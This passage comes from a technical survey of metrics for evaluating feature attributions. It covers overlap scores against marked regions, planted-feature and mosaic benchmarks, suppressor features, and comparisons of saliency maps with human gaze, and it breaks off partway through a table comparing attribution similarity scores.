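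On the other seven, Chen and colleagues compared attributions from a single network with three kinds of average over several networks. Inside share and IoU ranked the four approaches in opposite orders. Averaging over five separately trained networks gave the highest IoU (0.30, against 0.26 for the single network) and the lowest inside share (0.15, against 0.17). This is possible because IoU depends only on which points rank highest, while inside share also counts the many small attributions elsewhere.

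A more common rule rescales the attributions to run from 0 to 1, selects everything above a threshold, and averages the IoU over many thresholds. The average depends on how evenly the values are spread. Suppose a region has two pixels, the model relies on one nine times as much as on the other, and the attributions are correct at 0.9 and 0.1. After rescaling, most thresholds select only the first pixel. With 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, the average IoU is 0.55, whereas two equal attributions would get 1.

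*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) applies these 19 thresholds to photographs with outlined objects. Its method, ERIG, beat the next best by about 28% on average on the overlap measures, but by only 0.44% on insertion, deletion and a similar test. On one network, ERIG and the older method IDGI had nearly the same insertion areas (0.489 and 0.492), but their IoUs were 0.162 and 0.021. IDGI weights pixels by their squared gradients, which probably gives a few pixels such large values that most thresholds select almost no others. Much of ERIG's lead in overlap may therefore come from its more even values rather than from identifying the important pixels better.

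They also report pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the selection classifies correctly as object or background. An empty selection scores the background's share of the image, so this measure barely distinguishes the methods. On the same network, all six scored between 0.63 and 0.66.

### Ranked features and underlined words

Information retrieval has measures for ranked lists of documents that also work for ranked lists of features. Precision at k is the share of the top k features that people marked, and the pointing game is precision at 1. Recall at k is the share of the marked features that appear in the top k.

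F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For text, it is usually called token F1. Suppose a reader underlines "never fails to impress" in "Her acting never fails to impress", and the three words with the highest attributions are "acting", "fails" and "impress". Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57. For a single selection, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank two selections in the same order.

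Average precision does not require choosing k. It averages the precision values at the ranks of the marked features. ROC area also uses the whole ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked feature gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting half.

ROC area can be high even when the top of the ranking is useless. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, 100 of them marked, and an attribution ranks 500 unmarked pixels first, then the 100 marked ones, then the rest. Each marked pixel ranks above 9,400 of the 9,900 unmarked ones, so the ROC area is 0.95. But precision at 100 is 0 and average precision is 0.09, and someone who looks only at the brightest spots of the heatmap will see nothing relevant.

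| Metric | How it treats the attributions | Score of a uniform attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Keeps only the location of the highest | Region's size, with random tie-breaks |
| Inside share | Adds up absolute values, divides by the total | Region's size |
| IoU, selection as large as the region | Ranks, then cuts | About p/(2 − p) |
| IoU averaged over thresholds | Rescales to 0–1, then cuts repeatedly | Region's size or 0, depending on the rescaling |
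| Precision at k, token F1 | Ranks, then cuts at k | Region's size for precision; depends on k for F1 |
| Average precision | Ranks | Close to the region's size if there are many features |
| ROC area | Ranks | 0.5 |

Doubling every attribution changes none of these scores. Only the inside share adds attributions up, and it divides by their total, so it doesn't show whether they satisfy completeness. None of the metrics compares a sum of attributions with the model's output. Many studies also discard signs by taking absolute values first, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted class ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it. If a study ranks signed values instead, the same word falls to the bottom of the list, so published scores are comparable only if the studies treat signs the same way.

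### A correct attribution that scores zero

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known case from 2019 in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark when a classifier had to tell horses from cars. An extreme version, with a photograph divided into ten patches as features, shows how overlap measures work in such a case. Annotators mark patches 1 and 2, which contain the horse. The model relies only on patch 9, which contains the watermark, and outputs 1 if that patch is present and 0 otherwise.

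The correct attribution gives 1 to patch 9 and 0 to the others. The table compares it with three wrong ones. IoU here uses the patches with at least half of the highest attribution. When patches tie in rank, scores are averaged over random orders of the tied patches.

| Attribution | Pointing game | Inside share | IoU | Precision at 2 | Average precision | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
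| Correct: 1 for patch 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Wrong: ½ each for patches 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed: 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for patches 1, 2 and 9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Uniform: 0.1 for every patch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.5 |

The correct attribution comes last in every column, behind even the uniform one, and ties once with the mixed one. All four lists sum to 1, so all are complete, but tests that run the model separate them easily. Over all subsets of patches, the correct attribution has an LDS of 1 and the one that highlights the horse has an LDS of 0. Removing patch 9 immediately takes the output to 0, while removing patches 1 and 2 doesn't change it.

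A low overlap score can mean either that the attribution is bad or that the model relies on the wrong features. If the model relies on a watermark, for example, a developer who chose the method with the highest overlap would choose one that hides the watermark.

### Training a model for better-looking attributions

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined whether overlap and faithfulness improve together when training targets the attributions. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour. One set of networks learned only to classify the tumours. The other also learned to produce consistent attributions, so that flipping or cropping a scan would flip or crop its attribution map in the same way. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but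 neither set was trained on the outlines. The researchers computed the maps with Grad-CAM and tested the networks on patients whose scans were not used in training, in five different splits.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Inside share | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
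| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap measures rose clearly, but of the three removal test scores, one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the standard deviation across the five splits, so faithfulness may have risen or fallen a little. The two columns also come from different networks, and a removal curve depends on both the network and the ranking. These results are not good evidence that faithfulness improved, and Akter and colleagues conclude no more than that. The experiment covers one dataset, one attribution method and one random seed.

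The most striking results are for pituitary tumours. After ordinary training, the network classified 95% of them correctly, but the highest attribution fell inside the tumour in only 7% of scans, and the inside share was 3%. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The network may have used such information, in which case a low share would be correct and not a failure of Grad-CAM.

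Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied the same question using images where they controlled what the network could use. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs, added a shortcut, and trained networks to recognise the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then showed each network the clothing alone and the shortcut alone to find out what it had learned.

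They then tried to wean the networks off the shortcuts with four additions to training, separately and together:

- Sufficiency: train on extra images that show only the clothing.
- Uncertainty: train the network to be unsure when the clothing is covered.
- Invariance: penalise attribution outside the clothing.
- Alignment: reward attribution maps that resemble the clothing's outline.

Invariance and alignment, which act on the attributions, improved them most. They raised the inside share by up to 14 percentage points on average. They raised accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts, where relying on the shortcut no longer helps, by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which changes the training images, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the networks rely more on the clothing, but it improved the inside share less. It worked best for squares and backgrounds, which disappear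 when only the clothing is left, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

The gains in overlap also depended on how closely the attribution method resembled the plain gradients used in training. Overlap improved similarly for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients, but it improved less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. If the networks had simply switched to relying on the clothing, all six methods should have shown it.

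Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness with a removal test that compares removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first, giving more weight to the early steps. The scores did not track accuracy or overlap. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, training for sufficiency made a standard network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. Faithfulness also fell in another case, where combined training moved both the network and its attributions from the coloured square towards the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the attributions moved further than the network did. Without that training, attributions could be quite faithful, because the network relied on the square and they correctly highlighted it.

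### Planting a feature that the model has to use

The same set-up suggests a reply to the watermark example. If researchers plant a feature and show that the model uses it, overlap with that feature can be evidence of faithfulness. For a network that relies on the coloured square, the marked region is the square, and an attribution that highlights the clothing should get a low score.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark along these lines. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed one or the other from the test images:

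| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so each network clearly relies on its own part of the image and doesn't need the other. Both networks see the same images, so Yang and Kim compare the average attribution on the object's pixels between the two and expect a large difference. An attribution method that highlights dogs because they have sharp outlines will highlight them for both networks and score near zero. A second measure uses only the scene network and counts how often the pasted object gets less attribution than the scenery it covers.

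These tests show only which part matters more. Yang and Kim also tried to vary importance gradually by pasting a dog into all images of one scene class, then two, and so on up to ten. The more classes have a dog, the less it helps to identify any one of them. Removing the dog from bamboo forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had dogs, and by at most 2 points from seven classes on. These results support dividing the dogs into important and unimportant better than they support ranking them at ten levels of importance.

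Clark and colleagues show why the comparison between two networks matters. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each, under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks in the first condition used the watermark, since their ROC area as classifiers fell from 0.92 on similar test images to 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs.

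For five attribution methods, they then divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This equals the inside share divided by the region's size. The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it wasn't, whatever the network had learned. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative in training or equally common in both classes explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

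All five methods would have scored well at finding watermarks on a benchmark that contained only the first kind of network. Clark and colleagues warn that the same could happen with artificial lesions in medical scans if they stand out from the tissue around them. Part of the effect may come from the reference input, since some of the methods multiply by the pixel's value or by its difference from a black image. When the researchers reversed the colour code so that bright pixels had low values, two of the methods attributed less to the watermark than to the same area without it.

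Some of the attribution in the other conditions may have been correct. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test images contained one, with an ROC area of 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermark probably affected their outputs. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also have learned to subtract them from the image. But neither possibility explains why the ratio hardly changed when the watermark became informative.

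### Image mosaics

In 2022, Arias-Duart and colleagues proposed a test that uses mosaics and doesn't require pasting or removing anything. It arranges four photographs in a square, two of a target class and two of other classes, and measures how much of the positive attribution for the target class falls on the two photographs of that class. If the model can tell the classes apart, most of the evidence for "cat" should be in the pictures of cats.

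Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended this to negative attributions. They treat positive attribution on target photographs as true positives and positive attribution on the others as false positives. Negative attribution counts as false negatives on target photographs and true negatives elsewhere. They add up amounts of attribution where a classifier's evaluation would count cases. Suppose that the target photographs contain +6 and −1 in total and the others +2 and −3. Then

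- precision = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75,
- recall = 6 / (6 + 1) = 0.86,
- specificity = 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6,
- F1 = 0.8.

Unlike most overlap measures, these scores use the signs of the attribution values. This exposed a weakness in B-cos, a type of network that produces its own attributions. B-cos had high precision, but its specificity was close to 0 because it produced hardly any negative values. Precision alone would not have shown this, but it is the only one of these scores that works for methods such as Grad-CAM, which never produce negative values.

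Half of each mosaic belongs to the target class, so uninformative attributions score about 0.5. Fresz and colleagues tested the scores on an easy pair of classes, tabby cats and sports cars, and a hard pair, two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog. As they expected, precision was much lower for the dogs, because features that indicate one breed also appear in photographs of the other. Such a low score reflects the model and the classes more than the attribution method.

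Mosaics have other weaknesses. An attribution that highlights a single pixel in one cat photograph gets a perfect score, although the user learns almost nothing from it. The scores also ignore where in a photograph the attribution falls. If all the cats sit on the same kind of sofa and the model has learned to recognise the sofa, attributions to the cat and to the sofa count equally.

The basic assumption can also fail, because a network can use a neighbouring photograph as evidence. Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter version of the test by Rao and colleagues, who gave the network a separate output stage for each photograph, with no access to the other three. Any attribution outside the right photograph must then be wrong, but the test applies to a modified network.

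### Correct for the data or correct for the model

Researchers can decide which features matter in artificial data, but a model trained on the data may use the features differently. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates records with 20 features, and in its simplest dataset the first five determine the class. It takes the correct attributions from the formula that generated the data and tests attribution methods on a neural network that reached 92% accuracy. Given that accuracy, the network probably uses those five features, but it may weight them differently from the formula.

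The gap widens when features are correlated. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) uses ten groups of five correlated features and defines the true importance as equal within each group. The paper acknowledges that other definitions are valid, since a model may use only one of two correlated features. *Null importance* (2026) avoids the problem by using the generating formula in place of a trained model, so that data and model agree by construction. In one of its datasets, every useful feature has a closely correlated double that the formula ignores. Attributing importance to the double is then a mistake if the attribution is supposed to describe what the formula uses. However, the test doesn't show how well attributions work on the irregular functions that networks learn.

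The opposite approach derives the correct attribution from the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-generated birds with removable beaks, wings and other parts. They remove one part, run the model again, and take the drop in output as that part's true importance. FunnyBirds' training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on.

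With black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, LIME had by far the best ROC area, 0.93, compared with 0.51 for integrated gradients. But LIME came last on a measure of how closely the attributions match the true importance of each pixel, where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.29, and integrated gradients scored 0.38. LIME separated the bird from the background, which is enough for a high ROC area, but didn't identify which parts of the bird mattered. The pixel-by-pixel scores varied so much between images that the methods' ranking on this measure is uncertain.

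A true importance of this kind still depends on the choice to remove each part alone from the full input, as occlusion does. In the three-feature model, this gives 1.5, 0.5 and 1, so the exact Shapley values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1 would be penalised. If a bird's beak and wings were each enough to identify it, both would have a true importance of 0.

The choice visibly affected the same study's test on tabular data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered each feature by one hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output. For such a small step, the change is almost exactly proportional to the gradient, so the plain gradient scored 0.98, while the next best method scored 0.78 and Kernel SHAP 0.60. This result shows that the gradient is good at predicting the effects of tiny changes, but it doesn't mean that Kernel SHAP is bad at its own task.

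### Features that help without being related to the target

Even a planted feature with a known role can be hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference, and a second sensor records only the interference. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so it needs the second sensor even though that sensor alone carries no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

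If the signal is 1 and the interference is 3, the sensors read 4 and 3, and the model outputs 4 − 3 = 1. With zeros as the reference, the correct additive attributions are 4 and −3. A benchmark that marks only the first sensor as relevant gives this attribution an inside share of 4/7, or 0.57. An attribution of 1 and 0 gets a perfect share and is also complete, but it implies that removing the second sensor would change nothing, when the output would actually rise from 1 to 4.

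Photographs can contain suppressors as well. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of background pixels that reveal the lighting, which a model can use to correct the colours of an object. The paper notes that many benchmarks avoid the issue by keeping the background unrelated to the object. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the XAI-TRIS benchmark, which creates suppressors deliberately. Each XAI-TRIS image shows one of several block shapes in a noisy background. In one version, smoothing makes neighbouring noise pixels similar, so pixels beside the shape help the model estimate the noise on top of it. The benchmark counts only the shape's own pixels as relevant.

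Whether attribution to those neighbouring pixels is an error depends on what the attribution is for. Clark and colleagues follow a proposal that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This suits a doctor who is looking for signs of a disease and would waste time on a background pixel, but not an engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails. Clark and colleagues correctly object that removal tests give better scores for attribution to suppressors, but the tests should do this when the attribution is for the engineer.

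Checking each feature's association with the target separately would also exclude some features that both the doctor and the engineer need. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes pairs of features that are uninformative alone but informative together. For example, if the target is whether two tossed coins match, seeing only one coin doesn't help predict it, so a benchmark that marked features one at a time would mark neither coin.

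## Comparing attributions with where people look

Researchers can also record where people look instead of asking them to mark what is relevant. An eye tracker logs a person's fixations, the points in an image where the gaze rests for a moment. Blurring the fixations of several viewers gives a smooth gaze map, which is brightest where people looked most. Vision scientists developed or adapted metrics to compare such data with predictions of gaze, and other researchers now apply them to attributions.

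### Two meanings of "saliency map"

In vision science, a saliency map predicts where people will look. In work on explaining models, the term often means an attribution drawn over an image. Both are heatmaps, so software that scores one will accept the other.

In *UIGaze*, Song, Lee and Seo (2026) asked nine vision–language models, which take images and text, to list the points where people would look on 1,980 screenshots. They blurred the points into saliency maps and compared these with the gaze of 62 participants. The maps show the models' predictions of where people look, and don't show which pixels the models relied on.

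Researchers took metrics used to evaluate gaze predictions and applied them to attributions with little change. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps from chest X-ray models with the gaze of five radiologists. On one metric, the heatmaps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. In *VISTA*, Harshit and Tasdizen (2024) took both of their metrics from the literature on predicting gaze.

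### The metrics on a map with four cells

Let P be the map to score and Q the gaze map, each rescaled to sum to 1 over the pixels. The usual metrics are:

- Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS): subtract the mean of P from every pixel, divide by the standard deviation, and average the results over the fixated pixels. Chance is 0.
- Correlation coefficient (CC): the Pearson correlation between P and Q over all pixels.
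- Histogram similarity (SIM): Σ min(P, Q), which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ Q log(Q/P), which is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit.
- Earth mover's distance (EMD): the least work needed to turn P into Q, where work is the amount moved times the distance.
- ROC area: computed as for marked regions, with fixated pixels as the relevant ones.

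Lower is better for KL and EMD.

Suppose a map has four cells in a row, with values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and one person has looked once, at the first cell. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.112, so NSS is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.112 = 1.34. Squaring the values gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 and raises NSS to 1.50. The ROC area is 1 in both cases because the first cell still ranks highest.

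The other metrics need a gaze map. If blurring the fixation gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the scores are:

| Map, rescaled to sum to 1 | NSS | ROC area | CC | SIM | KL | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.34 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Squared: 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Second cell set to 0: 0.57, 0, 0.29, 0.14 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.627 | 0.67 | infinite | 0.50 |

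The map in the last row has the best NSS and the worst CC, SIM and KL. NSS depends only on the fixated cell's value relative to the map's mean and spread, while the other three are also affected by the zero in the second cell, where the gaze map has 0.3. That zero would make KL infinite, so software usually adds a tiny constant, and the size of the penalty then depends on that constant.

Squaring adds no information about the model, but it improves five of the six scores. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) shows that different metrics ranked the same gaze-prediction models very inconsistently, because each metric favours maps of a particular shape. It proposes turning each model into a probability distribution over fixations and deriving a separate map from it for every metric. Attributions don't come with such a distribution, so somebody would have to fit a conversion from attribution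 to gaze, and the score would partly measure that conversion.

### Which errors each metric punishes

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, tested the metrics on 300 photographs viewed by 39 people. They took each gaze map, set some of its brighter pixels to zero at random, and scored the damaged map against the original. The table gives the loss as a share of the gap between the best achievable score and that of a uniform map:

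| Metric | A quarter of bright pixels missing | Three quarters missing | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | 2% | 17% | Penalty grows with distance from the right place |
| CC | 15% | 50% | Treats missing and misplaced values alike |
| ROC area | 17% | 60% | Largely ignores low values in the wrong places |
| NSS | 19% | 52% | Behaves much like CC |
| SIM | 33% | 82% | Punishes missing values more than misplaced ones |
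| KL | 122% | 391% | Punishes zeros at fixated places severely |

A loss above 100% means that the damaged map did worse than a uniform one. This is a problem for attributions made of scattered bright pixels, which can score very badly on KL even if every bright pixel is in the right place. Real gaze has the same problem. When Bylinskii and colleagues used one person's gaze map to predict everyone else's fixations, its KL was 6.19, worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map. On SIM, it did only slightly better than the uniform map, scoring 0.38 to 0.33.

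EMD has a different weakness. If people look at two separate places, a map that highlights the empty space between them can score better than a map that matches one of the two exactly.

Bylinskii and colleagues recommend NSS or CC for general use, and the two usually agree. They recommend KL only for maps intended as probabilities, which attributions generally aren't.

### Correcting for the centre

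Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and people viewing pictures on a screen tend to look there anyway. In the same test, a blob at the centre that did not depend on the photograph had an ROC area of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for one person's gaze.

The shuffled ROC area corrects for this by comparing the fixated pixels with places where people looked in other images, which are also mostly central, instead of with pixels from the whole image. The central blob then gets 0.51 and the single person 0.64. However, it also penalizes a map whose centre is bright because the important object is there. Information gain instead measures how much better a map predicts the fixations than a central blob does, in bits per fixation.

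Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, measured how much of a score the centre of the image can account for. They showed 200 photographs to 49 people. Of these, 22 described the scene aloud and 27 said what a person in it was paying attention to. They compared where these people looked with the attention weights of four small captioning models and two larger public ones, Molmo and Qwen3.5. Many studies treat these weights as explanations, although they aren't meant to be added up.

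The metric was the Spearman correlation over pixels. Two people describing the same photograph agreed only at 0.25, so the researchers report each score as a percentage of human agreement. They then removed whatever the average gaze on the other 199 photographs could explain, both from the scores and from the human agreement:

| Map, describing task | Share of human agreement | With the centre removed |
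|---|---|---|
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 94% | −3% |
| Molmo, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 89% |
| GBVS, a gaze predictor based on contrast | 92% | 21% |
| Small model, convolutional encoder and LSTM decoder | 89% | 54% |
| Small model, transformer encoder and LSTM decoder | 83% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 66% | 32% |

Without the correction, Molmo appears no better than a fixed map that ignores the photograph. The correction also reverses the order of the two small models.

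Both small models in the table had almost uniform attention, spread over the equivalent of 195 of the image's 196 regions, whereas people's gaze covered about 26. Rank correlation doesn't measure this difference. Blurring raised every model's score by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points, and it also improved attributions under ROAR. For the models with transformer decoders, including the two public ones, the researchers also picked the attention head (one of many parallel sets of weights) that best matched gaze. They checked the choice on held-out photographs, so little of the result is due to luck, but Molmo's 94% applies to only one head out of 784.

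### Model heatmaps scored against gaze

*VISTA* contains 508 images, each with a description and the recorded gaze of the one person who described it. Harshit and Tasdizen compared this gaze with the heatmaps of models that match images to text. The heatmaps of the smaller version of BLIP matched the gaze best, with a CC of 0.24 and a ROC area of 0.63. CLIP scored 0.13 and 0.57, and ViLT scored −0.02 and 0.49, which is close to chance.

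These numbers are low, but one viewer per image is a noisy target. In the test by Bylinskii and colleagues, one person's gaze had a CC of only 0.53 with everyone else's. Harshit and Tasdizen also didn't correct for centre bias, because they saw none when they inspected the data. Scoring a central blob would have been a better check.

Averaging over more viewers helps, but the average maps of two groups can still differ. In *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction*, Wu, Konermann and colleagues (2025) recorded where nine people looked in 300 photographs that 15 others had viewed for an earlier study with a different eye tracker. The two groups' average maps had a CC of 0.50, so an attribution with that score would match the earlier group about as well as the new viewers did. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the newer tracker, which was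 built into a pair of glasses and was less accurate.

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of image classifier on images of birds, chest X-rays and faces. Twenty-five people without expert knowledge had to tell the bird species apart, one radiologist read the X-rays, and 20 people looked freely at the faces. The table gives Jensen–Shannon similarity first and CC second. Jensen–Shannon similarity is based on a symmetric version of KL and runs from 0 to 1.

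| Network and attribution method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional), Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ViT (transformer), ViTLRP | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba (state-space), MambaLRP | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

On X-rays, Vision Mamba has by far the highest similarity (SIM) but no correlation (CC). Stefani and colleagues conclude that its attributions are in the right region but have the wrong intensities. Another possible explanation is that both maps are spread thinly over the image. For example, the four-cell maps 0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 have a SIM of 0.98 and a CC of 0, although neither singles out any region. Scoring a uniform map would help decide between the two explanations.

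Each network in the table also has its own attribution method, so we can't separate the effect of the network from the effect of the method. The method alone can make a large difference. Replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM on the same ResNet-50 raised the similarity on X-rays from 0.55 to 0.74 and the CC from 0.15 to 0.35.

Agreement with gaze didn't follow accuracy either. When the researchers froze most of the ViT and trained little more than its last layer, its accuracy on X-rays fell from 81% to 74%, while similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.65. They describe this as an improvement in interpretability, but CC fell from 0.16 to −0.04, so whether agreement rose or fell depends on the metric.

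### Signs, sums and what the model uses

Attributions often have negative values, but gaze maps don't, because they record how much people look at each place. Suppose a model's output is 0.4 above its output at the reference input, and the four cells have attributions of 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These sum to 0.4, so they satisfy completeness. SIM, KL and EMD can't use the −0.3, so researchers either drop the sign or set the value to zero, as Stefani and colleagues did for Vision Mamba. Dropping the sign produces the first row of the four-cell table, with an NSS of 1.34, and setting the value to zero produces the last row, with an NSS of 1.52. NSS can also use the signed values directly, which gives 1.18.

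Rescaling the map to sum to 1 removes any remaining additive meaning. The original attributions predict that removing the first two cells lowers the output by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The predicted drop becomes 0.7 if the signs are removed, or 0.57 if the negative value is instead set to zero and the map is rescaled. A gaze score therefore doesn't show whether sums of attributions predict changes in the output.

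As with marked regions, a model doesn't have to use what people look at. Gaze is further complicated because people don't necessarily use what they look at. Stefani and colleagues found that viewers of faces looked mostly at the nose and the area around the eyes, and suggest that this is a convenient point from which to take in the whole face. Their convolutional network's attributions were strongest around the mouth and cheeks, which could well be the best evidence for a smile.

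Gaze also depends on the task. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's predictions of where people would look while searching an image correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people who were searching, but at only 0.15 with the gaze of people looking freely at the same images. In the face experiment, the viewers had no task while the networks were classifying emotions, so this difference may explain some of the mismatch.

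Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, tested agreement with people and faithfulness side by side. The model was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, answering questions about photographs. The human maps came from VQA-HAT, a dataset in which people used a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred picture they needed to answer a question, so they show deliberate choices and not eye movements. NSS treats the top 5% of each human map as fixated. The removal tests stop after 30% of the image:

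| Map | NSS | Rank correlation | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.01 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Human map | – | – | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The human maps beat every attribution method at predicting which regions the model needed. An overlap score requires separate evidence like this, which suggests that on these questions the model mostly relied on what people found useful. The evidence isn't conclusive, because human maps highlight compact regions, and restoring a compact region to a blurred photograph may help the model for reasons unrelated to its original answer.

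Shen also cites an earlier study that used a different attribution method on the same dataset, found a rank correlation of −0.20, and concluded that such models attend to different things than people do. Shen argues that this result may reflect the attribution method. That is plausible given how much the methods in the table differ, although GLIMPSE's +0.25 also came from a different model and possibly different questions.

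### Measuring similarity for its own sake

These metrics are well suited to measuring how similar human and model attention are, which is what Harshit and Tasdizen set out to do. Stefani and colleagues likewise say they don't consider a model better just because it resembles people. A hospital, for example, might want to know whether a classifier relies on the same parts of an X-ray as its radiologists do, and could use low scores to choose cases for review.

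Answering that question requires an attribution that has already passed tests of faithfulness, and gaze from people doing the same task as the model. It also requires comparison scores for a second person, a central blob and a uniform map. A low score can then be informative without indicating an error. When Shen asked a model what type of tennis court a photograph showed, it correctly answered clay. GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines, while people had concentrated on the player.

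## Scoring similarity between attributions and concentration within one

Gaze metrics compare an attribution with a map that people produced. Similar formulas can compare two attributions, and some scores need only one. Neither kind of score requires annotators or ablations.

Researchers compare attributions from different methods for the same prediction, from one method before and after a small change to the input, and from one method before and after replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers. High similarity counts as good in the first two comparisons and bad in the third.

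### Top-k overlap and structural similarity

Spearman correlation over all features measures whether two attributions rank everything alike. Top-k overlap uses only the k features with the largest absolute values in each attribution:

top-k overlap = number of features in both top-k lists / k.

In the three-feature model, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so features 1 and 2 rank highest. Removing each feature alone gives 1.5, 0.5 and 1, so features 1 and 3 rank highest. The top-2 overlap is ½ and the Spearman correlation is 0.5, although both lists are correct. The top-k lists of two random rankings of d features overlap by k/d on average, so an overlap of 0.7 is far above chance for the top 5 of 1,000 features but no better than chance for the top 5 of 7.

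The structural similarity index (SSIM), borrowed from image-quality assessment, slides a small window over two images, computes

SSIM = [ (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] × [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

at each position, and averages the results. Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean values in the window, σ_A² and σ_B² the variances, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Identical images score 1.

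The table compares the four-cell attribution from the gaze example (0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) with altered copies. The SSIM values use all four cells as one window and leave out the constants.

| Altered copy | Spearman, with signs | Spearman, absolute values | Top-2 overlap | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: 0.8, −0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
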